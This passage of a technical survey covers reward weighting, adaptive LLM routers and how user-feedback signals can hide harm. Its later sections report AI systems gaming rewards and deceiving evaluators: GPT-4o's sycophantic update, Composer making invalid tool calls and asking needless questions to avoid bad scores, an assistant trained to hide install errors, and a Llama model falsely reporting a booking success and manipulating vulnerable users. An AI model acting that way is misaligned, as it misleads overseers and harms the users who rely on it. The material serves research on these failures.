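The table compares fixed and adaptive weights under two training algorithms. GRPO adds up the rewards and then compares each reply's total with those of other replies to the same prompt, while GDPO standardises each reward separately before adding them up.

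| Method and test | GRPO, fixed | GRPO, adaptive | GDPO, fixed | GDPO, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAW, tool calls, 1.5 billion parameters (%) | 32.55 | 33.53 | 33.82 | 34.02 |
| SAW, tool calls, 3 billion parameters (%) | 36.27 | 36.35 | 35.58 | 36.62 |
| SAW, Reddit summaries (out of 20) | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |
| AdaReward, RewardBench (%) | 87.45 | 89.98 | 89.74 | 91.33 |
| AdaReward, RM-Bench (%) | 83.98 | 85.64 | 84.98 | 87.54 |

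Adaptive weights helped in every comparison, though some of SAW's gains were tiny. SAW added less than 3 percent to the training time, while a method that computes a separate gradient for each reward added about 160 to 190 percent. He et al. tested SAW with only two rewards.

These rules do the opposite of LASeR, which favours the reward model whose preferences the policy learns most easily. AdaReward gives more weight to a reward on which the policy still does badly. So does *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), whose weights grow exponentially with the gap between a reward's running average and 1. This is sensible if every reward is valid, but it can give a bad one more weight. A reward that returned random numbers between 0 and 1 would keep a coefficient of variation of 0.58. If it were combined with the nearly learned correctness reward above, SAW would give it 96 percent of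 the weight. Qian and colleagues' method is partly protected against this because its verdict reward compares the judge's answer with a human label and has a minimum weight of 3. Giving one reward more weight can also weaken another that was limiting a fault, as happened in the GPT-4o update described in a later section.

### Which methods have a regret guarantee

Son and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected regret of their discounted DPO, where regret is the policy's shortfall in expected reward under current preferences. The bound applies to a policy trained once on a fixed dataset, not to a sequence of choices among reward models, and it requires the policy's log-probabilities to be linear in known features, up to normalisation. Ackermann and colleagues bound the error of the refitted reward model, but their result applies to the full importance weights, not to the flattened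 ones in their experiments.

Neither LASeR nor BayesianRouter has a guarantee that limits labelling errors. LinUCB and Thompson sampling have regret bounds when the expected reward is a fixed linear function of the features. But the policy changes with every batch, which changes both the features and the training loss in LASeR, and the loss in BayesianRouter. EXP3 doesn't need the linear assumption, but Nguyen and colleagues write its update with a learning rate of 1. With four reward models, the standard bound then exceeds the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. Even with a better learning rate, the bound would limit regret in rescaled training loss, which may have little to do with wrong labels. Qian and colleagues and He and colleagues support their weighting rules only with experiments.

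Label-efficient Hedge, which learns from a limited number of human labels, has a guarantee for labelling errors. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Wu and Lu compared their selectors with it.

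## How well does choosing among models in live service work?

A router has to keep choosing models for as long as the service exists, whereas a training run ends. Published tests of routers mostly replay stored benchmark results. The best-documented live case is the router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5. Public evidence shows how often it used the slower models and how people reacted, but not how often it chose well.

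### Why a router's data become outdated

A router gets feedback only on the model it chooses for each query, as *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) points out, so its data on the other models become outdated.

Providers change their models often. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 10 January 2026 the company shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at two settings and, by mistake, at a third. It corrected the mistake on 4 February. A router relying on scores from before the change would probably have overrated the third setting for those 25 days.

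An update can also make a model the router had passed over the better choice. Until October 2025, OpenAI's router sent conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. An update then made the faster GPT-5 Instant equally good at handling these conversations, and OpenAI routed them to Instant instead. OpenAI knew about the improvement because it had made the update, but an outside router would have had to try Instant again to detect it.

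A price change, such as OpenAI's halving of GPT-4o's input price in 2024, can change which model is worth its cost, but the quality data remain valid. A new model has no data yet. *OrcaRouter* keeps a separate regression for each model, so an operator can add a model without changing the estimates for the others.

### ParetoBandit

Taberner-Miller built ParetoBandit to handle all of these changes while keeping average spending below a limit. It extends LinUCB, which predicts each model's reward from features of the prompt and adds a bonus for uncertainty. For a prompt with features x, ParetoBandit picks the model a with the highest value of

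$$x^\top\hat\theta_a+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{x^\top M_a^{-1}x}{\gamma^{\,n_a}}}-(0.3+\lambda)\,c_a,\qquad \gamma=0.997.$$

The discount γ reduces each observation's weight by 0.3 percent per request, so the weight halves after 231 requests. It also raises model a's bonus as nₐ, the number of requests since the router last used that model, grows. After 231 requests without use, the bonus is 1.4 times as large, and it stops growing at 14 times, after about 1,760 requests.

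The last term penalizes cost. The price cₐ is on a logarithmic scale, where a model that costs ten times as much as another scores one third higher. λ starts at zero, rises while recent spending exceeds the limit and falls while spending is below it. If spending stays at twice the limit, λ rises by 0.05 per request, so the penalty doubles after six requests. While λ is above zero, the router also excludes any model that costs more than the highest price in the pool divided by 1 + λ, so the most expensive model is unavailable until λ returns to zero.

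The test used 11,983 prompts from nine public benchmarks, with stored replies from three models. A judge model, DeepSeek-R1, scored each reply. Most of the prompts were used to set the router's starting estimates and to tune it. The results come from the remaining 1,824 prompts, with 20 random seeds.

| Model | Cost per request | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | $0.000029 | 0.793 |
| Mistral-Large | $0.00053 | 0.923 |
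| Gemini-2.5-Pro | $0.015 | 0.932 |

When nothing changed, and with a limit of $0.00023 per request, the router reached 92 percent of Gemini's score at 2 percent of the cost by sending 56 percent of the prompts to Llama and 44 percent to Mistral. A random mix in the same proportions would have averaged 0.850, compared with about 0.857 for the router, so matching models to prompts added little. With no effective limit, the router scored about 0.928, slightly less than Gemini alone.

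### A simulated fault

Taberner-Miller simulated a silent fault in a test with three phases of 608 prompts each. In the second phase, Mistral's score fell to 0.75, about 18 percent below normal, while its price stayed the same. With a moderate spending limit of $0.00066 per request, Mistral's share of the prompts fell from 71 to 50 percent. In the third phase, its score returned to normal, but its share rose only to 54 percent. The average reward recovered to 0.863, or 97.5 percent of its level in the first phase.

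That recovery is less impressive than it sounds, because the third phase reuses the first phase's prompts and a router that had ignored the fault would have returned to about 100 percent at once. Reacting probably gained little during the fault. The spending limit allowed very few extra requests to Gemini, so most of the diverted prompts must have gone to Llama, which was only 0.04 better than the faulty Mistral. Judging by the models' average scores, the gain was about 0.01 per request during the fault, compared with a loss of 0.022 per request afterwards. Reacting to a fault this short may therefore have lost more than it gained. If the fault had been permanent, reacting would have been right, and the router should have stopped using Mistral almost entirely.

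The router took longer to recover from more severe faults. The reward returned to at least 97 percent of its initial level within 608 requests when the fault lowered quality by up to about 17 percent, and within 1,216 requests when it lowered quality by up to about 30 percent. Without a spending limit, the router kept its reward steady during the original fault by using Gemini more, which raised costs by 24 percent.

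ParetoBandit handled price changes and new models well. When Gemini became almost free, the average reward rose by 0.071 under the tightest spending limit, and after the old price returned, spending settled within 5 percent of each limit. A version with discounting but no spending control then spent 5.5 times the tightest limit. In another test, a fourth model joined the pool and received 20 prompts regardless of its score. ParetoBandit adopted the model within about 142 requests in all 80 runs when it was good and cheap, and rejected it in every run when it was bad.

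### What the replay leaves out

In the replay, every request gets a score, whereas a live service might score only one request in ten, often after a delay. The discount depends on the number of requests, not the number of scores, so a memory of about 333 requests would hold only about 33 scores across all three models. The router must estimate 26 coefficients for each model, so it would need a longer memory, which would slow its reaction to a fault.

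The choice of discount also depended on the kind of shift in the test. Tuning for an unchanging environment favoured no discounting. Taberner-Miller therefore tuned the router partly on a simulated failure of Mistral, which used different prompts from the test but lasted about as long as the fault in it.

The rewards are scores from one judge, DeepSeek-R1. Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rescored the replies to 2,000 of the prompts. On average, they ranked the three models in the same order as DeepSeek-R1, but they agreed with it about the best model for a given prompt only about half the time. Taberner-Miller notes that many of these disagreements concern near-ties, and that following DeepSeek-R1's choices still earns over 97 percent of the highest possible reward under either of the other judges. But sending every prompt to Gemini would have earned more, averaging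 0.964 rather than 0.955 under GPT-4.1-mini and 0.928 rather than 0.923 under Claude. Leaving cost aside, anyone who trusted the other judges would therefore have gained nothing by following DeepSeek-R1's preferences for each prompt.

ParetoBandit has no regret bound either. Its parts come from methods that have one, but Taberner-Miller acknowledges that the way it controls spending invalidates the standard proof and that discounting rules out an alternative proof.

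### DR-SPARSE and the price of audits

In *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, Lee and Wong (2026) prove a regret theorem by assuming better feedback. Their router, DR-SPARSE, audits a random share ρ of requests by running them on every model and scoring all the replies. It predicts each model's reward and costs from the audits in the last W requests, using only the s most informative features. To allow for error, it then lowers each predicted reward and raises each predicted cost by a margin. This penalises uncertain models, which ParetoBandit favours because it gets feedback on a model only by using it. DR-SPARSE can be more cautious because its audits cover every model.

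The theorem compares the router with a policy that knows every model's current expected reward and cost but must also spend at a steady rate. If the models' expected rewards and costs drift by a total of V over T requests, the regret is at most of order

$$W+T\sqrt{\frac{s}{\rho W}}+WV+\sqrt T,$$

up to logarithms. The second term is for noise and the third for drift, the same trade-off as for other sliding windows, except that a window of W requests holds only about ρW audits. The first term covers the start, before the window is full, and the last covers the control of spending.

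For 100,000 requests, seven useful features, V = 1 and audits of one request in ten, the noise and drift terms are both about 8,900 when the window is about 8,900 requests. Halving the window would halve the drift term but raise the noise term to about 12,600. If the router audited only one request in a hundred, the two terms would be equal at a window of about 19,100 requests, and both would be slightly more than double their earlier value.

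The bound thus includes the harm from auditing too little, but not the compute used for audits, which Lee and Wong assign to a separate budget. Their simulation audits 28 percent of requests on four models, which typically use 0.13, 0.27, 0.39 and 0.66 units of compute per request. Running the three models that the router did not choose on each audited request would add about 0.32 units per request, averaged over all requests. This is slightly more than the 0.31 units that the router may use to serve users.

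The theorem also assumes that prediction errors stay below a quarter of the smallest cost of using any model, which is about 0.03 in the simulation. An update that suddenly changes a model's quality by more than this limit violates the assumption until the old data leave the window. The guarantee therefore suits gradual drift better than abrupt updates.

The simulation used 4,800 artificial requests with 28 features, seven of which mattered. The mix of requests and the quality of some models changed twice. DR-SPARSE reached 97.6 percent of the utility of a policy that knew the true averages, both with a window of 700 requests and when it kept all its data. A version that stopped learning after the first 400 requests reached 96.9 percent. Continued learning therefore helped a little, but forgetting old data made no measurable difference. Lee and Wong say that the simulation doesn't establish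 how large the gains would be with real language models.

### Learning from retries

Users also give a free signal when they ask the same question again. Bae, Son and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials*, treat a retry as a sign that the reply failed, and its absence as a sign that the user was satisfied. In the simplest version, the chance that a user accepts model j's reply to a prompt with features x is

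$$\frac{e^{x^\top\theta_j}}{1+e^{x^\top\theta_j}},$$

where θⱼ is an unknown list of coefficients for that model. A rejected question goes back into the queue, so bad choices also slow the service down. If 0.7 new questions arrive per round and the system answers one per round, the queue grows without limit unless users accept more than 70 percent of the replies.

The algorithm chooses both which waiting question to answer and which model answers it. It usually uses Thompson sampling to find the pair with the highest chance of acceptance. With a probability that falls as 1/√t over t rounds, it instead sends a newly arrived question to the next model in rotation. Its regret grows as d^{3/2}√t, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of coefficients. The expected difference between its queue length and the shortest achievable length shrinks roughly as t^{−1/4}.

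The guarantee assumes that the coefficients never change, so it does not cover updates to the models. Retries are also an uncertain sign of dissatisfaction. Users who give up or believe a wrong answer count as satisfied because they don't retry, while users who retry only to see a second version count as dissatisfied. Bae and colleagues leave the effects of users' patience and of slow replies to future work.

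They tested the routing on three benchmark collections, with simulated retries. They set the chance that a simulated user accepts a reply by subtracting a cost penalty from its benchmark score and rescaling the result across models to between 0.1 and 0.99. A simulated user may therefore reject a correct reply because it was expensive to produce, which a real user would not know. On RouterBench, with 11 models, the algorithm's average queue after 5,000 rounds was 3.8 questions longer than the optimal policy's, compared with 110 longer for the best router trained in advance and 330 longer for random choice.

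Another test used real WildChat conversations, but only to decide the order in which to answer questions. All the replies came from one model, so the test could not route questions between models. Bae and colleagues inferred a retry when the same IP address sent a nearly identical opening prompt again. They explain that no public logs exist from real services with several models.

### Evidence from live traffic

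Cost is one reason for the lack of live tests. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) calls them prohibitively expensive and replays RouterBench data instead. Sridhar and colleagues also tested their router on benchmark data, using surrogate rewards. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns individual users' preferences, but leaves changes in those preferences to future work.

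OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model. According to the launch text, continuous training on user behaviour and measured correctness improves the router over time, but the text gives no figures on how well the router chooses. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the router's architecture or the training methods.

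The clearest measurements concern usage. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said shortly after the launch that the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. These figures show that the router changed which models people used, but they don't measure how many of the extra requests needed a reasoning model, or how many requests that needed one still went to the fast model.

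Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained about worse performance from GPT-5, which many people blamed on the router. But Altman said the router had been out of service for much of launch day, which may have made GPT-5 seem less capable (9to5Mac, 2025). Some of the early complaints may therefore reflect the absence of routing rather than bad choices by the router.

OpenAI withdrew automatic switching from its free plan and its low-cost Go plan in December 2025 to give users more choice, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The Decoder cites an unnamed source who said that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. If that is right, some users may have left because of replies that were slower but more accurate. A router that learns from users' switches could likewise come to favor speed over accuracy and avoid the reasoning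 model on questions that need it. Paid plans kept automatic switching, which has been an optional setting since March 2026, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026).

None of these figures comes from an experiment that randomly assigned users to the router or a fixed model. Lee and Wong outline a live test that would measure total quality within a fixed budget. It would start with few audits and large safety margins, record the router's recommendations before acting on them, and keep high-risk requests away from models not validated for such requests.

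## When can good measured results hide real harm?

A selector that learns from clicks, ratings or a judge's scores can have low regret on those signals while the true loss stays high. The difference comes from errors in the signal, and collecting more of the same signal does not remove it.

### Regret on the signal and regret on the loss

Let sₜ(i) be the loss that the signal suggests for candidate i in round t, and let eₜ(i) = ℓₜ(i) − sₜ(i) be the harm that the signal misses. If i\* is the candidate with the lowest true total loss, then

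$$\sum_t \big[\ell_t(i_t)-\ell_t(i^*)\big] = \sum_t \big[s_t(i_t)-s_t(i^*)\big] + \sum_t \big[e_t(i_t)-e_t(i^*)\big].$$

The left side is the static regret on the true loss. The first sum on the right is at most the static regret on the signal, because i\* cannot look better than the best-looking candidate. Therefore

$$\text{regret on the loss} \;\le\; \text{regret on the signal} + \sum_t \big[e_t(i_t)-e_t(i^*)\big].$$

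An error that favours one candidate adds up for as long as the selector uses that candidate, whereas an error that is the same for every candidate cancels when candidates are compared.

Suppose model A flatters users and has a true loss of 0.30, but the loss estimated from its ratings is 0.15. Model B has a true loss of 0.20, and its ratings are accurate. A selector that always uses A has no regret as measured by the ratings, but a true regret of 0.1 per round. Running EXP3 for a million rounds instead of 10,000 reduces its bound on measured regret from 0.017 to 0.0017 per round, but the true regret stays near 0.1.

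Research on corrupted feedback studies the same problem for random losses. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) lets an adversary change the observed losses by a total of C, and proves that the regret between two candidates must grow roughly in proportion to C. This is tolerable if the fault ends, but a constant bias of 0.15 makes C grow in proportion to the number of rounds. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) points out that standard selectors such as UCB can do much worse, because even a little corruption can make them drop the best candidate.

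User ratings are probably biased toward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, including when the user described manipulation or deception. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic (excessively agreeable) replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Yet these replies made them less inclined to act considerately towards others.

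### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this bias reached a product. OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. For an update to GPT-4o, it added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

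A small change in the weight given to user ratings can make training favour flattery over honesty. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main signal but 0.5 higher on user ratings. If user ratings are added to the main signal with a weight of 0.3, the honest reply wins by 0.05. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.05, and training pushes the policy towards flattery on every such prompt.

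OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company had several sources of evidence.

| Source | What it indicated | What it could not reveal |
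|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results | Sycophancy, which none of the launch tests measured |
| Safety tests | Mostly whether a malicious user could cause direct harm | Harm from agreeing with an ordinary user |
| A/B test, which gave a small group of users the new version | Users seemed to like it | Whether the replies they liked were good for them |
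| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | How common or serious the problem was |
| Use after launch | A clear problem within about two days | Anything before the whole user base had the update |

A larger A/B test would only have measured users' approval more precisely. The test was also a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the reward had also used in training. Before launch, only the expert testers' feedback suggested a problem, and they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to launch because users responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

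OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the A/B results look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. This may help with replies that users come to regret, but it would not help if people stay satisfied with flattery. Some seem to, since some of the participants wanted to use the sycophantic model again.

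OpenAI published no measurements and called its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. Meta has published figures for a similar reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would mark a reply with a heart. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights fixed at 0.7 and 0.3, and tested three versions of the policy on at least a million live prompts each.

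| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the policy learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the one that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye in every reply. Anyone who judged the versions by hearts alone would have chosen that one. The reward model predicted hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the live rate of hearts across ten earlier models. But only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the 28 percent gain means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues could see the harm because they also had a helpfulness score from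 a model trained on expert comparisons.

### Retraining a coding model every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, uses its customers' behaviour to retrain its coding model, Composer. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from use of the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs a set of tests and deploys the new version if they show no significant decline. A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version in training, which avoids much of the shift that makes old comparisons unreliable in RLHF.

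In A/B tests, the model's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and replies came 10.3 percent faster. The account gives no margins of error.

During training, Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call, so these calls never received a negative reward, and Composer began to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the model succeeds on 30 percent of a type of task. A valid attempt scores −0.4 on average and a discarded example scores 0, so training favours the invalid call. Cursor corrected this by counting invalid calls as failures.

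Composer also learned to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward ever made asking another question worse than making an edit, and the share of replies with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function.

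In both cases the model influenced which of its failures were scored. Importance weighting could not have corrected for the broken calls, because they had zero probability of being scored.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than on a simulated benchmark, because people with work to finish notice when the model does not help. That is plausible for broken calls and needless questions, which users see at once. It is less convincing for a security flaw in code that otherwise works, because the user keeps the code and the edit counts as a success.

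### Evaluators who see only part of the work

When an AI system runs programs or searches the web, much of its work is hidden from evaluators. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns when evaluators see only part of what happened. It assumes that an evaluator forms a belief about the hidden part and compares outcomes by their expected value under that belief, choosing between them according to the Bradley–Terry model. Under these assumptions, training favours whatever looks best to the evaluator, even with unlimited comparisons.

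In the main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. It can run the second installation normally or with an option that hides error messages. The evaluator sees only a log. In the table, a hidden error is 1 point worse than a visible one, and an evaluator who sees no message about CUDA thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install CUDA.

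| Outcome after the driver is in place | True value | Log entry for CUDA | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | Success | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error visible | −4 | Error | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | −5 | None | −2 |
| No attempt | 1 | None | −2 |

The last two outcomes look the same, so the evaluator scores both at −2, the average of 1 and −5. If the installation succeeds half the time, running it normally is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 on average. Hiding errors is worth only (11 − 5)/2 = 3.0, but the evaluator scores it at (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. To prevent it here, the evaluator would have to believe with a probability above 5/6 that a missing message means a hidden failure.

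Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10 percent of the time, so the best choice is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1. If the evaluator is 90 percent sure that silence hides a failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. A normal attempt is worth −2.5 and appears to be worth the same, so the assistant makes a pointless attempt just to have something in the log. The paper's term for sacrificing true value to make a good impression is overjustification. The paper proves that when observations are deterministic, a policy that looks optimal but is not must show at least one of these two faults, compared with a truly optimal policy that does not look optimal. The result also covers DPO.

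Training can sometimes correct for the evaluator's beliefs if the developer knows them. This correction produced the best policy in three of four small experiments. It failed in the example above because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant hid errors, so the comparisons do not determine how bad hiding errors is. In partial monitoring terms, the game is "hopeless", and someone has to audit the hidden part of at least some runs.

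Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observed similar behaviour in a language model. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. The model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

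In another setting, simulated users asked for therapeutic advice, and only 2 percent of them rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others suitable advice. This kind of harm barely changes an average: if the loss for 2 percent of users rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the overall average rises from 0.100 to 0.116, and the ratings improve because those users are pleased. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model often did no worse than before training. Adding safety data or filtering the training data with a judge model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were language models, so the experiments do not show how many real people would give such ratings.

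### Harm that cannot be undone

The harm discussed so far is averaged over many rounds, and a developer who detects it can change the model. Regret bounds protect much less against harm when a single round can cause a disaster. They assume that each round's loss is at most 1, so if a loss of 1 means a disaster, EXP3's bound of 333 for four candidates and 10,000 rounds permits 333 disasters. Average regret can go to zero as the run gets longer even if the system causes one disaster in every run.

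Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, states in *low stakes alignment* when this is not a concern. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts, where "long" means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. More formally, let ρ be the most that one decision can change the expected outcome, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards, and let k be the number of rounds before the system can learn from a decision. The goal is to fall short of a well-aligned model by at most the order of

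$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

With ρ = 1 and a million rounds, the bound is 10,000 for k = 10, or 0.01 per round. For k = 1,000 it is a million, or 1 per round, which guarantees nothing. Faster retraining therefore reduces the stakes, so Cursor's five-hour cycle is an advantage. The GPT-4o update was in full use from Friday until about Tuesday, on a service with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI could restore the old model, but a user who had quit a job on the updated model's advice might not be able to get the job back.

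Under this condition, the system may do badly after a distribution shift, but retraining corrects it before the total harm becomes large. Christiano notes that the standard proof of the √T rate requires convex losses, which neural networks do not have, but expects a similar rate in practice. The argument also depends on a training objective that reflects the real harm. Without one, things can get worse through thousands of small decisions, none of which people understand well enough to object to.

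### Asking a mentor for help

If the stakes are high, a system that learns only by trial and error cannot be safe, because an untried action may be excellent or disastrous. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore let the system ask a mentor, who says what they would do with the current input. The payoff μₜ in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the system never observes it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product

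$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

A 0.0001 risk of catastrophe per round leaves a 37 percent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of avoiding it over 10,000 rounds, even though the average risk looks negligible. Low average regret is therefore not enough, and total regret has to approach zero as the run gets longer.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general if the system asks for advice in only a vanishing share of rounds. Their construction divides the inputs into many sections and chooses which of two actions is safe separately for each section, so advice about one section doesn't help in the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections get no advice, and the system guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess adds only 0.000025 to the risk on average, but together they reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 0.001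 percent, compared with 100 percent for a mentor who knows the safe actions.

The positive result needs two main assumptions.

- *Local generalization.* Using the mentor's action for a similar input x′ instead of the one for x changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′.
- *A learnable mentor.* The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version requires a finite VC dimension d, which limits how many inputs the policies can label in every possible way, and inputs that do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. Another allows arbitrary inputs but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter limit on the class.

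The algorithm runs label-efficient Hedge over the policies in the class, using the mentor's answers to randomly timed questions as labels. Hedge proposes an action for each input. If the mentor has not recommended that action for any sufficiently similar input, the algorithm asks the mentor and follows the advice. Hedge keeps the number of wrong actions small, and the similarity check limits the risk from each.

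If each input is described by n numbers and there are T rounds, the total regret is of order T^{−1/(2n+1)} and the number of questions is of order T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}, ignoring constants and logarithms. For n = 1, L = 1 and a million rounds, that is about 100,000 questions and 100 wrong actions. Each wrong action adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so they add at most 0.01 in total.

Avoiding catastrophe is not sufficient for a useful system, because one that does nothing may be perfectly safe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to rewards in an environment where some actions have permanent effects. They compare the system's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, as policy regret does, so a system that ruins its situation gets no credit for making the best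 of the ruins. The regret and the number of questions are both of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

again without constants and logarithms. For a million rounds this is about 32,000 at n = 1, but about 534,000 at n = 10, so the system would need help in more than half of all rounds. Descriptions of prompts usually have far more than ten coordinates. A set of mentor decisions from before launch could reduce the number of questions considerably, but the theorem does not include one.

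Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use because it needs an efficient way to handle the class of policies and an exact measure of similarity, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. The guarantee also measures performance only relative to the mentor. If the mentor judges an installation by its log, the system can match the mentor's decisions perfectly and still leave failures the log doesn't show.
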